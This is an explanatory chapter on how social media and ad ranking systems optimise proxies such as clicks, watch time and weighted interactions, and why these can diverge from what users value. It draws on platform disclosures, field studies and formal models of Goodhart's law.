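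The chapter acknowledges that engineers often don't know the true objective and that members of a team may disagree about it. It therefore advises them to train on the simple proxy and put other considerations into a separate layer that does the final ranking. It also argues that the choice of proxy matters little at first, since early improvements tend to raise clicks, time on the site and daily users together. That is plausible when a page is full of irrelevant items, which people neither click nor want, but less plausible once the obvious mistakes have been fixed.

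Clicks arrive at once, and they are plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million interactions. He quotes YouTube researchers who said in 2016 that they trained on completed views instead of survey answers and thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed views.

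Tests of slower measures can take months, so platforms reserve them for a few important decisions. Facebook ran one on notifications and found that sending more raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so the wrong policy would have looked better in an ordinary short test.

### Checking clicks against purchases

In advertising, researchers have an unusual chance to compare clicks with the goal they stand in for, because advertisers can often record who buys. Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, studied 58 campaigns from 2011, mostly using data from m6d, the targeting company where they worked. In each campaign, they showed display ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for one to five months. They recorded which browsers clicked, which later visited the brand's website and which bought something.

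For each campaign, the researchers trained three models, one to predict clicks, one to predict site visits and one to predict purchases. They then tested how well each model predicted which browsers would go on to buy. Their main score was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer, so guessing scores 0.5. The models trained on clicks averaged 0.49, with a median of 0.51, so they were no better than chance at predicting who would buy. The models trained on purchases averaged 0.53, which is modest but reliably above chance.

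A second score measures how many future buyers an advertiser would reach if it could afford to show ads to only a fifth of the audience. If 100 people are going to buy, a random fifth of the audience will contain about 20 of them. With the fullest set of features, the fifth chosen by models trained on clicks would contain about 18, compared with 24 for models trained on purchases and 32 for models trained on site visits.

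Site visits, another proxy, were better training data than purchases, the real goal, because purchases are so rare. Almost half the campaigns had fewer than one purchase per million ads shown, and a model with a handful of examples mostly learns noise. Site visits are much more common, and the people who make them evidently resemble buyers. Clicks are also common, but the people who click don't resemble buyers. The advantage of site visits over purchases seemed to disappear in campaigns with many purchases, though there were too few of these to be sure.

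Dalessandro and colleagues suspect that the ad industry helped create this gap by judging ads by their click rates. After years of this, many ads flashed or promised prizes, sometimes at the expense of the brand's message. If they are right, clicks may once have been a better proxy for purchases than they were by 2011. The study covers display ads for products sold online, so its numbers don't apply to news articles.

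An advertiser also can't use clicks alone to find out whether an ad caused any purchases. That requires comparing people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't. Collecting more click data doesn't help, because people who never saw the ad can't have clicked on it.

### YouTube replaces clicks with minutes

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared about video views above all. He says in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) that they used machine learning to maximise clicks and that views soared.

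Then the team noticed that people were hopping from video to video instead of finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and get a video of a man in his living room talking about the fight. The disappointed viewer would try another video, and then another, and the system counted each click as a success. Disappointment was therefore increasing clicks on YouTube, whereas the teaser in the example of the three articles merely fails to discourage them.

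On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views, the previous measure of success, fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow recalls near panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. YouTube extended the change to its search results later that year.

In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told video makers that its earlier system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks. The new system would favour videos that increased a viewer's total viewing time, including time spent on whatever they watched next. YouTube described the early results as "less clicking, more watching". It took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said the increase also created more opportunities to earn revenue.

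The first of these claims needs more support than the company gave it. Watch time would rise after such a change whether people found better videos or videos like the 12-minute one in the example. Business Insider reports that average watch time reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier, which shows that the system was very good at increasing its new target. The fight video is better evidence for the change, because it is hard to see how anyone benefits from a misleading thumbnail.

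Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube wanted to measure more than minutes watched. The company was developing a measure called "quality watch time" but had not yet decided how it would work.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In 2010, Facebook ranked posts in its News Feed with a formula that engineers had written by hand. The formula combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of post and the post's age. Facebook later used machine learning to predict what users would do, but people still had to decide how much each action should count.

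In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would give more weight to interaction between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the change from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. The documents also show a motive he did not stress: comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

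The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Narayanan pieced together how the ranking worked from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. In symbols, his account comes to this:

$$\text{score} = a \sum_k w_k P_k$$

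Pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k, such as liking or commenting. The weight wₖ is the number of points for that action, and the multiplier a reflects how close the user is to the poster. The model learns the probabilities from data, and people choose the weights.

Suppose a like is worth one point, a significant comment is worth 30, and two equally close friends each post something. With invented probabilities, a holiday photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. A political quarrel has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 and ranks higher. If a comment were worth five points instead, the photo would rank higher, by 0.35 to 0.25. The predictions are the same in both cases, and Facebook could not tell from the data which weight was right.

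Narayanan sees the closeness multiplier as an attempt to counteract the effects of optimising for engagement. If people engaged more with friends than with brands, the model would learn that without a multiplier. Facebook added the preference for friends by hand, much as Aftenposten's editors add news value, apparently because it expected a long-term benefit that the predictions could not capture.

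By Facebook's own account, the results were mixed. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Company researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured. Meanwhile, publishers and political parties were adapting their posts to the formula.

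Facebook then changed the weights. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that each emoji reaction, including the angry face, had counted as much as five likes since 2017. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* puts their value at one and a half likes from 2020. According to Narayanan, reshares fell from 30 points to 1.5 the same year, while comments kept a high weight. He thinks this may have backfired by favouring posts that start arguments, but no leaked document shows whether it did.

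The formula also boosted posts likely to gather comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Staff proposed extending it to other subjects. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

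Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric as a better stand-in for users' well-being. Two years later, a change meant to protect users had to avoid lowering MSI. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the engineering executive in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits.

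### What platforms report optimising in 2026

Large platforms now combine many more predictions, but most are still about what users will do. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the Facebook feed uses more than 100 prediction models. They estimate, among other things, how likely someone is to click on a post, share it, read its comments or watch its video, and for how long. The system combines the results into a "relevance score", weighting them differently for different people. For someone who never presses the like button, time spent reading may be a better sign of interest.

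Meta acknowledges that no single prediction perfectly measures value, and it also predicts whether users would say in a survey that a post was "worth your time". Its list of models puts predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time in the most frequently used group, and the survey prediction in a lower group.

Meta's reports to investors cover a narrower set of measures. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, described the largest single improvement yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. It increased the number of sessions by 0.15%, with particularly strong gains in reshares and time spent, which she called "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". YouTube drew much the same conclusion from watch time in 2012. The call shows what Meta counts as an improvement, but it is an incomplete guide to what the ranking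 aims at, because earnings calls focus on measures that bring in revenue.

Li reported that recent changes had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) by 15.7%. Meta can therefore report a measure much closer to the advertiser's goal than clicks, but it reported no comparable figure for whether users were glad of the time they had spent.

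Language models are improving predictions of what people will do. On Instagram, a language model now analyses the topic and tone of every public Reel and feed post. Zuckerberg told investors that these models also give the company a deeper understanding of people's goals. That understanding could narrow the gap between what the system optimises and what its designers want if the ranking rule gave weight to those goals. Otherwise, it only makes estimates of the same actions, such as clicks, more accurate.

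Tubular Labs, a company that sells video analytics, says in *What Is YouTube Watch Time?* that YouTube now uses surveys, likes and shares alongside watch time.

X has disclosed the most about its weights. In August 2026 it published its ranking code and the weight it gives each signal, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites a TechCrunch report. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions. X multiplies each one by its own weight and adds up the results. The predictions include replies, reposts, copied links and seconds spent looking at a post, as well as signs of displeasure such as muting, blocking and reporting. A like has one of the smallest positive weights.

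These weights can change at any time. According to an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, an earlier formula that Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, and the company had already updated the file once since releasing it.

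## What clicks say, and do not say, about what people value

When a platform ranks posts by predicted clicks, replies or watch time, it relies on an old idea from economics, that someone who could have had either of two things probably preferred the one they took. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that a person reports when asked a stated preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have tended to trust behaviour more, because answers may not predict what people do and may depend on how the question was asked.

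A click is therefore a kind of measurement. It measures what an article is worth to a reader only if three things are true:

1. The reader knows, before clicking, what the article will be worth to them.
2. The reader acts on that knowledge.
3. The page offers the articles the reader would most want, or something close to them.

Even then, a click suggests only that the reader expected the article to be better than the others on the screen and better than scrolling on, and it doesn't show by how much.

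### Clicking to find out

Someone deciding whether to click sees only a headline or a thumbnail, and often clicks to find out whether the item is any good. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls it "tolerance" when a person opens something out of curiosity, keeps going for a while and ends up uninterested. A program that learns from clicks records this as a success.

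Two surveys of users of CSDN, a large Chinese community for software developers, received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Almost all respondents (94%) had hesitated over a recommendation. 90% agreed that clicking on a product without then buying it or adding it to the cart implies a lack of real interest. 59% felt frustrated or felt that they had wasted their time when they had spent a long time on something before realising that they weren't interested.

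The respondents were mostly technical people, and the question about frustration listed the bad feelings before asking whether people had them, so 59% may be too high. A disappointing click can also be useful. Someone who looks at ten coats and buys one may be glad to have seen the other nine, but a click log doesn't distinguish this shopper from one who gave up in annoyance after the tenth.

Users sometimes click to steer the algorithm. Zou and colleagues describe earlier research in which people clicked on, liked or hid items to influence their later recommendations, even when these actions did not match their interest in the items. Such clicks depend on what users believe about the algorithm as well as on what they want to read.

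### Two selves and a bowl of chips

People also do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been right.

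They turn this into a mathematical model of a user and a platform. The platform aims to make the user as well off as possible but can observe only behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading the user rather than from greed.

The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay, taking into account what is likely to happen next. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all. Four quantities determine the result:

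- **v̄** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. While the reflective self wants more, the user gains v̄ − W per item, and this lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes an average of p/(1 − p) further items, and each one costs the user W and gives nothing in return. The expected number of items T and the expected net benefit S are therefore:

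$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

Suppose v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its items more moreish:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
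| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees sessions nearly triple in length, and then the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p can change, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit, because sessions keep getting longer until a visit is barely worthwhile.

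The platform can't tell from session length alone whether users are benefiting more or less. Suppose the average session grows from 5 items to 10. If better content raised q from 0.8 to 0.9, the user's benefit has doubled from 10 to 20, but if p rose from 0 to 5/6, it has halved to 5.

Moreishness can be good for users up to a point. If more moreish items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit may rise together at first and diverge later. Engagement can be misleading even when users have no impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold people's attention longer than one short video that answers their question, but benefit them less.

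Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximising engagement gives the user close to the best possible result if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The second condition resembles the one in the earlier news site example, where ranking by click probability worked perfectly if every opened article was worth the same.

The model doesn't measure how moreish any real feed is, but a platform could find out by asking people how they felt about a session and comparing their answers with the session's length. Under the model, reported benefit should eventually fall as sessions get longer if p is larger than q, and eventually rise if q is larger.

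Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to treat the reflective self as the real user, which is their most debatable step. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counted for something, the model would overstate the harm done by the extra items at the end of a session. The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get from a visit. A user who underestimated the time they would lose might keep coming back even though each visit left them worse off.

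### What the page never offered

Ranking by engagement could serve people badly even if they had no impulsive self and always picked the best option on the screen, because they can't pick what the platform doesn't show. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study this in a model with two types of item. Popular items have the same average value for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else, so that their average value across all users is zero.

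At each visit, the platform recommends two items and the user picks one or neither. Doing something else has an average value of zero. Each option's value also varies randomly from visit to visit, so people sometimes pick a type they don't usually like. If the two items have average values a and b, the standard formulas for this kind of choice are:

$$\text{chance of a pick} = \frac{e^{a}+e^{b}}{1+e^{a}+e^{b}} \qquad\qquad \text{average benefit} = \ln\left(1+e^{a}+e^{b}\right)$$

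Suppose popular items are worth 1 to every user, while niche items are worth 99 to the 1% of users who are fans and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If the platform shows everyone two popular items, users pick something 84.5% of the time and get an average benefit of 1.86. If it shows everyone one popular and one niche item, they pick something 75.8% of the time, but the average benefit rises to 2.38.

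Clicks fall while benefit rises because the fans were already likely to pick something. A niche item makes a fan more than fifty times better off, but it can only raise their chance of picking something from 84.5% to 100%. The other 99% of users lose one of their two good options, so they click less.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never recommending those items, so it never finds out who the fans are. They compare this with a policy that starts by showing everyone one item of each type and drops the niche items for users whose choices suggest that they aren't fans. The platform doesn't need to measure anyone's benefit to follow this policy.

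In the limit where fans are very rare, a platform that counts only the current visit loses 10.6% of its engagement under this policy, and users gain 29.3% in benefit. If the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, it loses only 0.12% of its engagement, and users gain 53.4% in benefit. The loss is so small because the trial usually lasts only a visit or two for people who aren't fans.

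The 53.4% figure depends heavily on how the model defines niche items. The model keeps their average value at zero, so the rarer the fans are, the more each of them has to love these items, and few people like anything 99 times as much as a popular alternative. In simulations with other patterns of taste, Besbes and colleagues still found a conflict between engagement and benefit, but mainly when few users liked the niche items. The underlying problem does not depend on the exact figure, because a log of clicks contains no evidence of demand for things that nobody has seen.

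### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

To test whether engagement matches what people say they want, researchers need a real engagement ranking and people's opinions of the posts it selects. Milli and colleagues collected both from 806 Twitter (now X) users in the United States between 11 and 27 February 2023.

Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The extension covered the page while recording so that they couldn't read the tweets. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other political side, and how it made them feel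 about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The chronological feed is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed, so a difference between the feeds is evidence of the ranking's effect.

The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary from tweet to tweet. A positive number means the engagement ranking scored higher.

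| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
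| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt happier after the engagement feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because a platform wants people to come back.

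Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, which made it clearly the better feed by revealed preference. People's stated preferences favoured it only slightly overall, and went against it for political tweets.

Overall, people said they wanted the ranking's tweets slightly more than the alternatives, which counts against the idea that the ranking simply exploits their weaknesses. But the alternatives were the newest tweets, selected without trying to predict what the reader would like. A system that learns from so much behaviour might have been expected to have a larger advantage.

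Milli and colleagues name several limits. They looked at each feed at one moment, so they could not measure lasting effects. Their participants were younger than American Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). Rating every tweet is different from scrolling past most of them, and participants may have tired of the questions. Readers may also have misjudged an author's emotions, although GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, gave broadly similar results when it labelled the same tweets. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often start following accounts it has shown them.

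### A reply can be an objection

Platforms record many actions besides clicks, and some are better evidence than others of what people value. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts available to those users.

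The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts the person followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. It was −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

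People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), likely because people often reply in order to disagree. The formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the system may have treated arguments as strong evidence of interest.

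This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues have not tested it with an experiment. The data on people's own actions are also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. A mismatch between a feed and a person's values is also not always a fault, because someone who cares most about kindness may still want to read about crime in their city.

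### Feeds and political attitudes

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt just after reading a tweet, and these feelings may fade. Other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks or months and then measured their attitudes.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. But over three months, the change had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so the algorithms had been filtering some of it out.

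*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment from the same election. For 23,377 Facebook users, researchers cut the content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They detected no effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other side and belief in false claims.

A more recent experiment suggests that the effect of switching feeds depends on which feed people start with. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative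 direction. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on their views. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, which is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

Gauthier and colleagues think that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm, so an experiment that only switches the algorithm off could miss its influence. That would help explain the Facebook results. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and their results come from one platform at one time.

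Together, these experiments give little support to the claim that engagement ranking makes people dislike the other party more, at least over a few months. They leave open whether people got what they wanted from their feeds, since a feed could waste someone's time without changing their politics.

### Are stated preferences the true objective?

If clicks are a flawed measure, one alternative is to optimise for people's answers about what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-ranking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they wanted to see less like it. The ten tweets with the highest scores formed a new feed.

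This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed.

The researchers warn that this kind of ranking could reinforce people's existing beliefs. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without tilting further towards the reader's own side.

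Milli and colleagues also contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion instead of politics. In that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice, in which case asking people to reflect will not remove it.

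Answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers excluded people without this gap, so the study doesn't show how common it is. They asked participants to design a feed for an invented person, partly because people designing their own might choose whatever made them look good. Participants favoured accuracy and diversity, but they also made room for entertainment and considered the person's social relationships. These choices were thoughtful, but they may differ from what participants would want for themselves when tired.

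*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of asking people what they want in a feed. When an interview determined the feed, 48% of participants preferred the result to a baseline feed and 29% preferred the baseline. With a structured manual method, 33% preferred the result and 28% preferred the baseline. People in both groups presumably had similar wishes, but the interview was better at turning them into a feed.

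A stated preference is also a proxy for what people value. Asking people what they prefer gives them a chance to reflect, which a click often doesn't, but embarrassment, fatigue or a badly worded question can distort their answers. When someone clicks on an article and later says they were glad to have read it, we can be fairly confident that it was worth reading. When the click and the answer disagree, we need more evidence to tell which is closer to what the person values.

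### Whose objective counts

Even a perfect measure of what each user values would leave out the interests of platforms and the public. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the platforms' business model as capturing attention for advertising revenue. This gives platforms a reason to prefer longer visits, whether or not users value the extra time. The public also has an interest in what millions of people read before an election.

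These interests diverged in an experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also ranked toxic ones lower. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties. The fifth added news from credible sources.

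Averaged over the five alternatives, the effects were small:

| Whose interest | What changed |
|---|---|
| The public | Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations |
| The platforms | Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X |
| The users | Reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, with no detectable effect on well-being |

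The fall in polarisation was equivalent to a drop of about 1.5 degrees, on a 100-degree scale, in the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other. Stray and colleagues say this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. They expect a larger effect if a platform ranked everyone's feed this way, partly because their extension could not change feeds in mobile apps. But 62% of their participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and the result might differ in a more typical group.

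They emphasise that a platform could reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement, and the increase on X supports this. But good experiences fell slightly, so the alternative rankings did a little worse than the usual ones if the true objective is for individual users to enjoy their feeds, and a little better if it is a less hostile electorate. Epstein and colleagues ask whether an algorithm should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each user separately. Data about clicks cannot settle this, because it is a normative decision in Hadfield-Menell's sense.

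Better surveys of users wouldn't settle what people value either. Suppose someone enjoys a cruel joke about the opposing political party, shares it, and truthfully says they want to see more. Their revealed and stated preferences agree, and the platform earns money from the extra time they spend. The people the joke is about may be worse off, but neither this user's clicks nor their survey answers would show it.

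## Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

An imperfect proxy can still be useful. Suppose a news site surveys readers about a random sample of its articles and finds that the proxy, click rate (M), correlates strongly with the true objective, value to readers (G). The correlation holds among ordinary articles, but the ranking rule picks the few with the highest M, and the survey may not have included any of them.

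Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score well on the proxy. A site applies far more pressure when it picks one article out of a million than when it picks one out of ten. As the pressure grows, the chosen article's proxy score (M) rises, but its value on the true objective (G) may rise, level off or fall. Overoptimisation is the stage at which M still rises while G falls.

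### Four ways for a proxy to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the failures into four kinds, which often occur together.

Noise causes a regressional effect. If M depends partly on luck, the articles with the highest M will tend to be lucky as well as good. For example, an article's first 200 readers might happen to include many fans of its subject, so its click rate starts high and then drops.

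An extremal effect occurs when selection moves outside the range where the relationship between the proxy and the true objective was observed. Among videos of ordinary length, people may well watch for longer when they enjoy the video. But a site that searches for the highest possible watch time might find all-night streams that play to people who have fallen asleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

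Both of these can happen when a site only selects among existing items. A causal effect requires the site to change something. For example, readers comment on articles they care about, so comments correlate with interest. But if the site starts opening the comment box automatically, it may get more comments without anyone caring more.

An adversarial effect involves other people pursuing their own aims. For example, a publisher who learns that the site rewards comments may end every article with a provocative question.

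The remedies differ. Waiting for more clicks reduces the luck in an article's click rate, but it doesn't stop the publisher.

### Picking the best of a thousand

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that

$$M = G + X$$

where X is the error in the proxy. Let G and X be independent, and let each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and its correlation with G is 0.71.

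The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. The highest M among 1,000 articles is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. G and X vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average, and the article with the highest M has a G of about 2.3.

An editor who expected the chosen article to have a G of 4.6 because that was its score would be disappointed. But selecting by the proxy still achieved about 70% of the possible gain, since a randomly picked article has an average G of 0 and selecting by a perfect measure would have given a G of 3.24.

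*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the general pattern. When a system picks the best of N items, the gain on the proxy grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N). A share ρ² of that gain is real, where ρ is the correlation between M and G, and the rest is error. Both the real gain and the error grow without limit as N increases. When the system picks from a million articles instead of a thousand, the winner's M rises from 4.6 to 6.9 and its G from 2.3 to 3.4.

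Among the top 0.1% of articles, the correlation between M and G is only about 0.25. Tighter selection would still find better articles, but someone who looked only at this group might conclude that the proxy had stopped working. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it benign when the correlation falls to zero but G keeps rising.

Engineers can also correct for the noise if they know how large it is. If X has variance σ² and G has variance 1, the best estimate of G is M/(1 + σ²). When every article has the same σ², the correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. When some scores are noisier than others, it can change the order. Suppose a new article has an M of 4 and a σ² of 3, because few people have seen it, and an older one has an M of 3 and a σ² of 0.5. The estimates of G are 1 and 2, so the older article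 should go first.

Most earlier work assumed that G and the error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and showed that the normal case stays benign even when the two are correlated, as long as G varies more than the error does. With normal distributions, the average relationship between M and G also has the same slope at the extremes as in the middle, so a survey of ordinary articles would show whether a proxy would do harm among the highest-scoring articles.

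### When a few errors are enormous

This reassurance depends on the errors following a bell curve, where very large errors almost never happen. Some other distributions have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Large errors are still rare in these distributions, but much more common than under a bell curve.

To show how much this matters, the next example keeps G the same but changes the error. Each error is now found by drawing a random number that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1, and subtracting 1.5 so that the errors average zero. The error's variance is 0.75, smaller than before, and M's correlation with G is slightly higher, at 0.76, so this M is the better proxy by the usual test. The table gives the average scores of the article with the highest M.

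| Articles to choose from | M, normal error | G, normal error | M, heavy-tailed error | G, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 134 | 0.04 |

With ten articles, the two proxies work equally well. With a thousand, the heavy-tailed proxy has lost most of its value, and with a million it is hardly better than picking at random. An error above 8.5 occurs about once in a thousand articles, while the chance of a G that high is less than one in a quadrillion. So an article with an enormous M almost certainly has an enormous error, and its G is probably ordinary.

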